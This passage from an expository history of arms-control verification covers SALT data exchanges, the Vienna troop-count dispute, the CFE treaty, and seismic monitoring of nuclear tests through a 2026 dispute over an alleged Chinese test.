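When an American delegate read out a number, the Soviet officers in the room already knew how many missiles they had, but they learned what the Americans knew, and the Americans could see that they had heard it. The cook's announcement in the picnic example works similarly. Under a common ceiling, a government has reason to correct an estimate of its missiles that is too high and to let one that is too low stand. A Soviet "yes" was therefore decent evidence that the Americans had not counted too many missiles but poor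 evidence that they had not missed any, so they had to rely on their satellites to check for missed ones.

### What the 1972 agreements protected

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The two countries checked compliance with the Interim Agreement by satellite, without inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

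In nearly identical wording, the two agreements gave national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, their first legal protection. In the Interim Agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. The ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a country that already built its submarines under a roof could go on doing so. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would handle questions about compliance.

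Under these rules, each government openly accepted the satellite photography that both already carried out. Before 1972, each side knew that the other was photographing its missile fields, but either might still have tried to blind the other's satellites or cover its own silos. Afterwards, putting a large new tarpaulin over a missile field would have breached the agreement, whatever was underneath. Each government could also expect the other to plan on being seen.

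The Interim Agreement needed few figures because it barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Satellites could detect a new silo even if the two countries had not agreed on how many already existed.

### How SALT II came to need a data base

SALT II was more demanding because it set equal ceilings. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads that strike separate targets, known as MIRVs. The two governments needed totals for both sides to see who had to cut and by how much.

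MIRVs were hard to count because a satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, the negotiators solved this by agreeing that once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, even if some carried a single warhead. Once a launcher had held or fired such a missile, every launcher of that type would count as a launcher of MIRVed missiles.

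Moscow accepted this in stages. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* reported to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the Soviet delegation would now count all launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. The delegation wanted to treat the missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as a special case. Soviet leaders had already indicated that they might count missiles by how they had been tested, but their delegation had not previously agreed in Geneva to the American position on launchers.

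Where no convention would work, the negotiators changed the limits to fit what satellites could detect. The treaty banned the SS-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile, because it seemed to share parts with the shorter-range SS-20, and American officials feared they could not tell the two apart once deployed.

The counting rules also made missile tests important evidence. A missile under test transmits signals about its performance, called telemetry, which the other side can intercept. In one series of tests over the Pacific, the Soviet Union hid these signals with a complex code, according to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*. The final treaty banned such coding whenever it would impede verification. The two sides could still disagree about when coding was allowed, since the side doing the testing would decide what the other needed to know.

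The idea of a formal data base seems to have come fairly late. The contents page of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), dated that November, lists an article on verification by national technical means and a protocol on verifying MIRVs, but nothing on data. The treaty signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 came with a memorandum in which both governments agreed on the forces each had on 1 November 1978. Each also declared its own forces as of the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces all three documents. The table gives the main figures from the two declarations. The totals are simple sums.

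| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – of which for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
| – of which for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| **Total launchers and bombers** | **2,283** | **2,504** |

### Why the Soviet declaration mattered

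Washington did not need these figures to know what the Soviet Union had, and according to the Federation's history, it did not rely on them for verification. They would also have been a weak check on American intelligence, because the Soviet side had heard American numbers for years and could have repeated them.

The official purpose of the declarations was to make sure both governments applied the treaty in the same way. Two honest governments can count the same missile field and reach different totals if they disagree about what counts as a launcher or which missiles have MIRVs. By declaring 608 land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs, Moscow showed that it was using the agreed rules and that they produced a number both sides could accept. The earlier memorandum had listed 576 in November 1978, so the Soviet Union was also reporting growth in its forces. Both sides promised to update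 the data at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

The declaration also gave the cuts a starting point. The ceiling of 2,400 would have fallen to 2,250 at the end of 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. If the Soviet Union had not declared its own figure, it could have disputed the American count of its forces and therefore the number it had to remove.

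A government also finds it harder to disown a number it has declared than one it has merely not contradicted. If a satellite had later found 30 Soviet silos beyond the declared total, Moscow could not have replied that the original count was an American mistake. The treaty even used the Soviet names for Soviet missiles. The text reproduced by the legal database Law Insider lists those with MIRVs as the RS-16, RS-18, RS-20 and RSM-50. The Americans had called the first three, which were based on land, the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18.

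This was a large concession for a government that had kept such things from its own diplomats, but it probably did little harm to its security. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, confirming a figure that a rival already has gives away almost nothing. Tsypkin noticed a similar pattern a decade later, when Soviet officials began admitting American visitors to military sites but mostly showed them equipment whose general characteristics US intelligence had already made public.

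### What the counts left out

SALT supports the idea that rivals can build an agreement on shared knowledge of what each side has, but the evidence was secret intelligence that one government disclosed to another in a closed room, so it was not public in the sense used in this reference. Ogarkov's request suggests that Moscow might have found the same figures harder to accept in front of a wider audience. Information about compliance was also secret. When the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (1979) held a hearing on how well the first agreements were working, it had to ask the administration to declassify the transcript before publishing it.

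The shared figures also covered launchers, but many of the worries of the late 1970s were about other things, including warheads. Because the 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, the Soviet Union could greatly increase the number of warheads on its land-based missiles. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the large American build-up that followed as mainly a reaction to this increase. SALT II limited the number of warheads on each type of missile but still allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had declared 608, so it could have added 212 even while cutting its overall total.

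A launcher count treats heavy and light missiles as equal, but James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary in the mid-1970s, worried about throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, he feared that Soviet strategists would one day realise that their larger missiles could destroy the American ones in their silos.

The counts also did not show what either side meant to do with its weapons. At Musgrove, Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's former defence secretary, recalled a fear that in a severe crisis a Soviet planner might persuade the leadership to strike first. Brown had always found this hard to believe but felt obliged to plan for it. Dobrynin found it ironic that neither side had intended a first strike, and thought that many issues could have been "solved on the spot" if this had been clear from the start. He and his colleagues could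 not have made it clear because they did not know their own country's military doctrine.

A candid account of Soviet doctrine in 1975 could have confirmed some of Washington's fears. Brezhnev had said publicly that the Soviet Union did not believe a nuclear war could be won and was not seeking superiority. Tsypkin reports that by 1990 Soviet civilian officials had acknowledged that this position had no effect on the real plans, which were to fight and win such a war. Statements about intentions are also much harder to check than silos, and a suspicious government could have dismissed a reassuring one as a lie.

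### How much did the data matter?

The missile data probably did more to determine what the agreements could limit than whether there would be any. The two governments reached agreement partly because they wanted to. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes (1972)* describe limits on Soviet missile defences as critically important to the ability of American missiles to get through, which was reason enough to want a deal. But however much both sides wanted equal ceilings, they would have had trouble negotiating them without an accepted count of Soviet launchers.

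The fate of SALT II fits this reading. Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it. The figures had not changed by January 1980, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Even so, each government announced that it would observe the treaty as long as the other did, and both continued to monitor each other by satellite. President Ronald Reagan kept to a version of this policy until May 1986, several years after the prospect of ratification had gone.

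Reagan ended the policy on the grounds that the Soviet Union had broken its commitments. The two states could see the same object and still disagree about whether it was allowed. For years, Moscow denied that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, although the radar's existence was no secret. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989, under a new leadership that wanted better relations with the West. The Soviet military command did not endorse the admission.

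## The Vienna troop talks, 1973–1989: fifteen years without an agreed count

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks (MBFR) opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973 and closed in February 1989 without an agreement. They were meant to shrink the armies that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact kept in Central Europe. Soviet diplomats had accepted American figures for Soviet weapons in the missile talks, but in Vienna the Pact eventually put forward its own troop figures. These were far below NATO's estimates, and the two sides argued about the difference for more than a decade.

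The talks covered forces in the two German states, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. France had troops in West Germany but refused to take part. Moscow kept Hungary and the some 40,000 Soviet soldiers there out of the area, according to *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

### Why equal ceilings needed a count

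NATO believed the Pact had more soldiers in the area and wanted each alliance to reduce to about 700,000 ground troops. The Pact maintained that the two sides were already roughly equal and proposed that each cut its forces by about 17 percent. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes how this led them to disagree about data as well. A percentage cut preserves the existing ratio, so the Pact could argue that nobody needed agreed totals. Under a common ceiling, each side's cut is its starting strength minus 700,000, so the two sides have to agree on the starting strength.

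In November 1973, NATO presented figures of 777,000 ground troops for itself and 925,000 for the Warsaw Pact. Cutting both by 17 percent would have left about 645,000 and 768,000, so most of the Pact's lead would have remained.

The Pact gave no figures of its own for more than two and a half years. In January 1976, Brezhnev suggested to Kissinger that the two superpowers begin by withdrawing troops equal to 2 or 3 percent of each alliance's forces in the area. The next morning, Kissinger asked Gromyko what number the percentage applied to, and Gromyko replied that Moscow was still considering that. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of official American documents, contains the exchange and the figures that the Pact tabled on 10 June 1976. It puts the total gap between these figures and NATO's estimates at 174,700, and Brady puts the gap in air forces at 17,700. These two gaps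 imply the Western estimates in the table.

| Warsaw Pact forces in the area, 1976 | Pact's figure | Western estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 805,000 | 962,000 | 157,000 |
| Air | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 |
| **Total** | **987,300** | **1,162,000** | **174,700** |

To reach 700,000 ground troops, the Pact would have had to remove 262,000 by NATO's estimate but only 105,000 by its own. NATO would have had to remove about 91,000 in either case. If NATO's estimate was right and the Pact removed only 105,000, the Pact would still have had 857,000 troops to NATO's 700,000. If the Pact's figure was right and it removed 262,000, it would have had only 543,000. Accepting the wrong number could therefore have left either side 157,000 troops short of the other.

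NATO's own total was not entirely settled either. In December 1976, the American delegate, Stanley Resor, gave it as 731,000 ground troops. His Soviet counterpart objected that earlier Western figures had included countries outside the talks. A cut of 91,000 implies a starting strength of 791,000, which is 60,000 more than Resor's figure. The difference is probably about the number of French troops he left out.

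### How NATO built its estimate

NATO's analysts listed the Pact's units and estimated how many men each contained. The CIA (1969) had no official Soviet tables of army organisation, so it inferred the structure of units from intelligence and Soviet military writing. It was confident about the wartime strength of standard divisions, but a division may have far fewer men in peacetime. Even if NATO had identified every unit correctly, overestimating the average number of men in each by a fifth would be enough to explain the gap.

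The CIA had already raised its estimate of Soviet ground troops in the area in July 1973, from 390,000 to about 460,000. Under one proposal Washington was considering, this increased the Soviet cut from 83,000 to 153,000 while the American cut stayed at 34,000. Two White House officials complained to Kissinger that the data was "turning to jelly". When the staff discussed explaining the change to the allies, Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, said it would make them look like fools.

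By December, the CIA (1973) had also more than doubled its estimate of Polish air force personnel, from 25,000 to 60,500. The CIA (1974) then raised its estimate of Soviet tanks by about 500, mainly because analysts now assumed that nearly all divisions had received more. The Pact's later figures could therefore have differed from NATO's without being false.

The two sides also disagreed about whom to count. Both had seemed willing to include all active soldiers and airmen and to leave out reservists, civilians, sailors and paramilitary forces. In 1976, the Pact argued that the count should also exclude soldiers whose jobs were done by civilians in NATO, and those who worked in military schools, clubs and institutes. It wanted to count a West German reserve force as active troops, or to exclude a Pact force of similar size. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform as a ground soldier, while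 the Pact classified people by the work they did.

NATO had left border guards and internal security troops out of its estimate, although the CIA put their number at 120,000 to 175,000 and some had tanks. They therefore cannot explain why NATO's estimate was higher.

In March 1978, both sides broke their totals down further, and the largest differences were in the figures for Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for figures for each division. The Pact objected that this would reveal how its forces were organised, and NATO could not promise that the extra detail would settle the dispute. NATO also guarded its own data. A working paper by NATO (1975) gave the figures for its own ground forces a higher classification than its estimates of the Pact's. A CIA history shows that some of the American evidence came from spies, and Western negotiators could hardly have shown it to the Pact. *The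 Military Balance*, a yearbook published in London, gave another count of the same forces that anyone could look up, but both sides relied on official figures.

### Obstacle or excuse?

The negotiations from 1978 give some support to the view that the missing baseline blocked an agreement. That June, the Pact accepted a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, on condition that NATO accept its data. In 1980, it also moved closer to the West's position on whether each country should have a separate limit. New figures that year showed the same gap of about 150,000 troops, and Brady described the need for agreed data as a remaining fundamental difference.

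Smaller cuts would not have avoided the problem. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's advisers, observed in 1973 that the margin of error in inspections might exceed a 5 percent cut. A CIA note on the talks, *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, warned that the agency had limited ability to detect Pact violations and, more importantly, to prove them.

The talks had poor prospects even before the two sides had different troop counts to argue about. Under NATO's opening plan, the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks, while the United States would withdraw 29,000 troops and leave their equipment behind. "No Soviet negotiator can sell this to the Politburo," Kissinger told the British defence minister in August 1973. An earlier paper by NATO (1972) had estimated that Moscow might think it could withdraw only about three of its 31 divisions in Eastern Europe.

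Several Western governments also had reasons to value the talks whether or not they succeeded. Senator Mike Mansfield was leading a campaign in Congress to bring American troops home. While the talks continued, the Nixon administration could argue that it needed those troops as bargaining chips. Hopmann (1978), in *Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR*, drew on interviews with officials from both alliances and found that West European governments were anxious to avoid replacing departing Americans, and that some also worried about relying too heavily on German soldiers. Moscow wanted a specific limit on the West German army, which West Germany opposed.

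Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies, examined the Pact's side of the talks using archives that included East German military files. He concludes that the Pact sought to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany, which suggests it would have resisted NATO's plan even with agreed figures. But he also finds that by the 1980s Soviet military leaders thought the balance was shifting towards the West, so their claims of parity may not have been entirely tactical. A 1987 Pact document listed 71 divisions and 76 brigades for NATO, and 73 divisions and 16 brigades for the Pact. Allowing for the smaller size of Pact divisions, this gave NATO a 1.5-to-1 advantage.

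In July 1988 the Pact's defence ministers discussed publishing their figures. According to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov, insisted that the numbers be exact. He said the West knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, so it would notice if the numbers were too low, and that if they were too high, on-site checks would expose the deception.

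Yazov did not say that the 1976 figures were false. But if Western estimates had been nearly as accurate then, the gap of 157,000 was too large to be an honest mistake by NATO and must have come from different definitions, deliberate understatement or both. The Pact also could not easily adopt NATO's estimate after presenting its own. Declarations had been useful in SALT because they committed a state to its figures, but in Vienna that commitment made a compromise harder.

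In December 1985 NATO offered to begin with small withdrawals before the two sides had agreed on troop totals, provided the Warsaw Pact accepted inspections. The offer tested how much the lack of an agreed count mattered. The two sides still did not reach an agreement, and in February 1988 the Federation of American Scientists described the talks as deadlocked over both initial troop data and verification. The lack of an agreed count was an obstacle to equal ceilings, but it probably mattered less than the Pact's unwillingness to make unequal cuts or accept close inspection.

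### Counting tanks instead of soldiers

By then, Soviet policy was changing. In *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov’s Report at the Warsaw Treaty*, Georgy Shakhnazarov (1988) told Gorbachev that the economies of almost all the East European allies were close to crisis, partly because of military spending. That December, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 without waiting for a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Balancing the Risks and Opportunities of Arms Control in Europe* noted that Moscow was now willing to accept inspections and unequal cuts, and to discuss whether the data was accurate.

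NATO published a new count of both alliances' forces in November 1988. Officials hoped this would push the Warsaw Pact to do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact published its own comprehensive figures in January 1989, and Air Force Magazine (1989) printed the two sets together.

| | Pact forces, NATO's count | Pact forces, Pact's count | NATO forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, Pact's count |
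|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 71,560 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 7,876 | 3,977 | 7,130 |

The Pact now admitted to more tanks than NATO had counted, perhaps partly because NATO had left out weapons in storage. The two sides disagreed more about NATO's tanks, which the Pact put at nearly twice NATO's figure. In December 1989, the magazine called these differences a major obstacle to the new talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which had opened that March. Yet the two sides signed a treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Both now wanted an agreement and had found a way to establish a baseline without accepting each other's estimates.

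The CFE treaty set equal limits on the weapons that each of the two groups of states could have between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. It did not limit soldiers. The treaty defined a tank as an armoured vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle, and an annex listed the existing models. Governments had much less room to argue about whether a T-72 counted than about whether a soldier who ran an army club did.

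Each state declared its weapons by unit and site and updated the information every year. Other states could then send inspectors to check the declarations. The treaty provided for especially frequent inspections during its first 120 days in force, to verify the starting figures. A state had to admit inspectors to declared sites, up to a quota, but could refuse requests to search elsewhere. Governments therefore gave up some military secrecy without opening every base to their rivals. They also had to destroy or convert most of the weapons above the limits, and inspectors could watch.

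The rules left some room for evasion. Before the treaty was complete, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow Arms for Arms Control* reported that Moscow might already have moved large numbers of tanks east of the Urals, where the limits would not apply. After signing, the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that their weapons no longer counted. This resembled the earlier dispute over which soldiers belonged to which force, but now the other governments could cite a signed text and a declared inventory. In June 1991, Moscow agreed to make up for the disputed weapons with other reductions. A separate political agreement limited troops in 1992, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, with each state choosing its own ceiling.

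The treaty took effect in 1992, and its members then destroyed or converted tens of thousands of weapons. In 1999, they signed a revised version that replaced the limits for two blocs with national limits. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007, ending its regular data exchanges and inspections. It cited NATO's failure to ratify the revised version, the alliance's enlargement and American plans for missile defences in Europe. On 7 November 2023, during its war against Ukraine, Russia completed its withdrawal, and the NATO members suspended their participation in response.

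## Seismology and the nuclear test ban: evidence that rivals built together

In the missile and troop talks, each government gathered its evidence alone, but negotiations on a nuclear test ban began with scientists from both blocs working together. They met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, before diplomats had written any treaty text, to work out how to detect secret tests. That work eventually led to a worldwide monitoring network in which the United States, Russia and China all take part, although the treaty it serves has still not taken effect.

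### Telling a test from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, producing strong compressional waves, known as P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. In most earthquakes, blocks of rock slip past each other and produce relatively stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They can also rule out an explosion if the source is deeper than anyone can drill.

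Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT) using a formula of the form m = A + B log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield, and A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known size. The constants depend on the local rock. With B at about 0.8, an error of 0.4 in magnitude changes the estimated yield about threefold.

The method becomes unreliable for small explosions, because weak signals reach few stations, and mines and minor earthquakes produce many similar ones. A state can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The surrounding rock then springs back instead of deforming permanently, and less energy escapes as seismic waves. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 report on decoupling by the US National Academy of Sciences.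 The largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in salt, and the report predicted a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. The state would also have to dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the radioactive gas. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding about one kiloton would take a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, and warns that gas can seep through cracks in hard rock.

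### The Geneva experts and the data that divided them

The Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958 with data from just one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the delegates bargained over the size of a monitoring network. The Soviet side wanted 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. In August, the delegates recommended a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave some earthquakes for inspectors to check, perhaps 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The conference did not settle who would decide when to inspect.

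The two governments also had different ideas of what the technical studies were for. Khrushchev had objected that a test ban was a political question, not a scientific one, and President Dwight Eisenhower had replied that technical studies had to come first. Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while Washington meant that the experts would find out whether one was feasible.

In January 1959, American negotiators presented results from Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada the previous October. They now thought the recommended network would identify 90 percent of events only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but scientists from both sides met again that November. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), found that the scientists split along national lines on almost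 everything, including the quality of the American seismographs. The Americans kept all the readings, while the Soviet scientists excluded those from the smaller explosions and those from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where P waves arrive weakly.

| | American analysis | Soviet analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for magnitude | 3.65 + log Y | 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
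| Earthquakes a year larger than that | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 such earthquakes. A formula that other researchers published in 1981 put a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two analyses. The American side made a much larger error on the question that mattered most for inspections. Its seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the number was approximately zero.

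Everyone in the room had the same readings and knew that the others had them, but they lacked the shared standard of interpretation that Lewis thought common knowledge required. National loyalty does not fully explain their disagreement. Two Americans, Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who wanted one, presented the theory of decoupling at the same meeting. Latter's calculation of a 300-fold reduction in the seismic signal overstated how much a cheat could muffle a test, but the effect was real.

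Even when the two governments agreed on a seismic limit, they could misjudge the size of the explosions it allowed. In 1960, both were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. Washington believed that this magnitude meant about 20 kilotons. By later formulas, it meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main site the Soviet Union later used in Kazakhstan, so the limit would have been four times as strict for Moscow.

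### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 and 1961, the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963, it was asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three. As Daley points out, neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also had not agreed on inspection procedures. The treaty they signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

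The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), traces such arguments from the Eisenhower administration to Bill Clinton's. Daley's warning that evidence alone cannot settle how much doubt to accept comes from this history. The gap between three and seven seems a clear example, since no measurement could have shown that five was the right number.

Yet doubts about seismology probably did affect the outcome. Richards and Zavales note that Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a full ban, and argue that the perceived weakness of the science did much to prevent one. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network the experts recommended. If the leaders had known in 1963 how few earthquakes would remain unexplained,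 they might have found it much easier to agree on how many inspections to allow.

From 1976, government scientists from East and West worked together in Geneva in the Group of Scientific Experts. Over two decades, they developed and tested ideas later used in the monitoring system for a full ban. A design for the trial network planned for 1995 had about 50 sites, far fewer than the 1958 plan, but its designers expected it to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. Because the group could work while governments still disagreed about a treaty, the technical plans were largely ready when serious negotiations began in the 1990s.

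### Did Soviet tests exceed 150 kilotons?

Meanwhile, the superpowers had agreed on a weaker limit. In July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the figure after learning that Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in another article called *The Politics of Verification*, argue that foreign stations could have monitored any of the three limits, and that Washington most likely chose the highest because it would interfere least with American weapons development.

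Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the United States had not ratified the treaty. American analysts, using a formula based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves, whereas the rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude there. Americans had seen this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula made their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska look like 300 kilotons.

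Richards and Zavales cite two formulas from later research that show the approximate size of the error. Magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Kazakhstan, where Y is the yield in kilotons. A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons. In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction, the 150-kiloton test in this example would still appear to be about 265 kilotons.

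From 1981, the American government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Defence officials also told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of measuring above 600. Soviet planners could not have counted on such a low reading. The Americans could also have narrowed the range by combining different types of seismic wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

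The obvious remedy was to put instruments near the Soviet test site and get the true yields of some past explosions. In May 1986, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had paused testing and did not resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to measure. They mattered at first because they showed that Moscow would let Americans monitor from its territory. Members of Congress then proposed 12 government stations. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union.

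President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushes it. The two governments tried it in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. At the Nevada test, with Soviet scientists present, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismographs gave 140. American officials reasonably declared the test legal, because any imperfect method will sometimes give a reading above the limit for a test just below it, and the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests.

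The Soviet Union also gave Washington the yields of five past tests. American officials refused to release these figures to American scientists, although, according to Van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had given permission. The scientists could still use four yields that a Soviet journal had published in 1989. Norwegian recordings of the four explosions matched the published yields to within about 30 percent, the accuracy that the Reagan administration claimed for CORRTEX.

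Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the verification dispute was mostly a way to delay a full ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because it could not detect secret tests and time spent on it held up a full ban. Both authors had a stake, since Paine worked for the group that had installed the Kazakh stations and Van der Vink for a consortium that ran later ones. But they cite the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, which found that CORRTEX would be little better than properly calibrated seismology.

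In 1990, the George H. W. Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September. The new data made the accusation harder to defend, but the Cold War was also ending, and technical reviews had found no basis for the accusation well before the administration softened it.

### One network for all signatories

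The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. By February 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but it cannot take effect until nine more ratify, including the United States, Russia and China. Its monitoring network already has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They record seismic waves, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material.

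The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Any signatory can receive the raw recordings as well as the centre's bulletins, so the United States and China can study the same signal, and each knows that the other can. But a host country can interrupt the flow of data from its stations. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking access to data from its stations.

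The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. More than 100 facilities picked up the last one, in September 2017, within hours, according to the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). The tests confirm that the network can detect explosions of that size, but they are weaker evidence that it can resolve a dispute, because North Korea announced them itself.

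### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China called the charge a groundless pretext for new American tests. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

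Floyd (2026) responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. He said the test-ban organisation's network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the country's ambassador in Vienna used this statement to refute the accusation.

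On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The station belongs to the test-ban organisation's network, ThePrint reported. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne threshold, and said nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

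The two statements are consistent, but readers could easily take the first to mean that the network had recorded nothing. The second gives little support to either side. It places the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site, but estimated locations can be well off when a signal is this weak.

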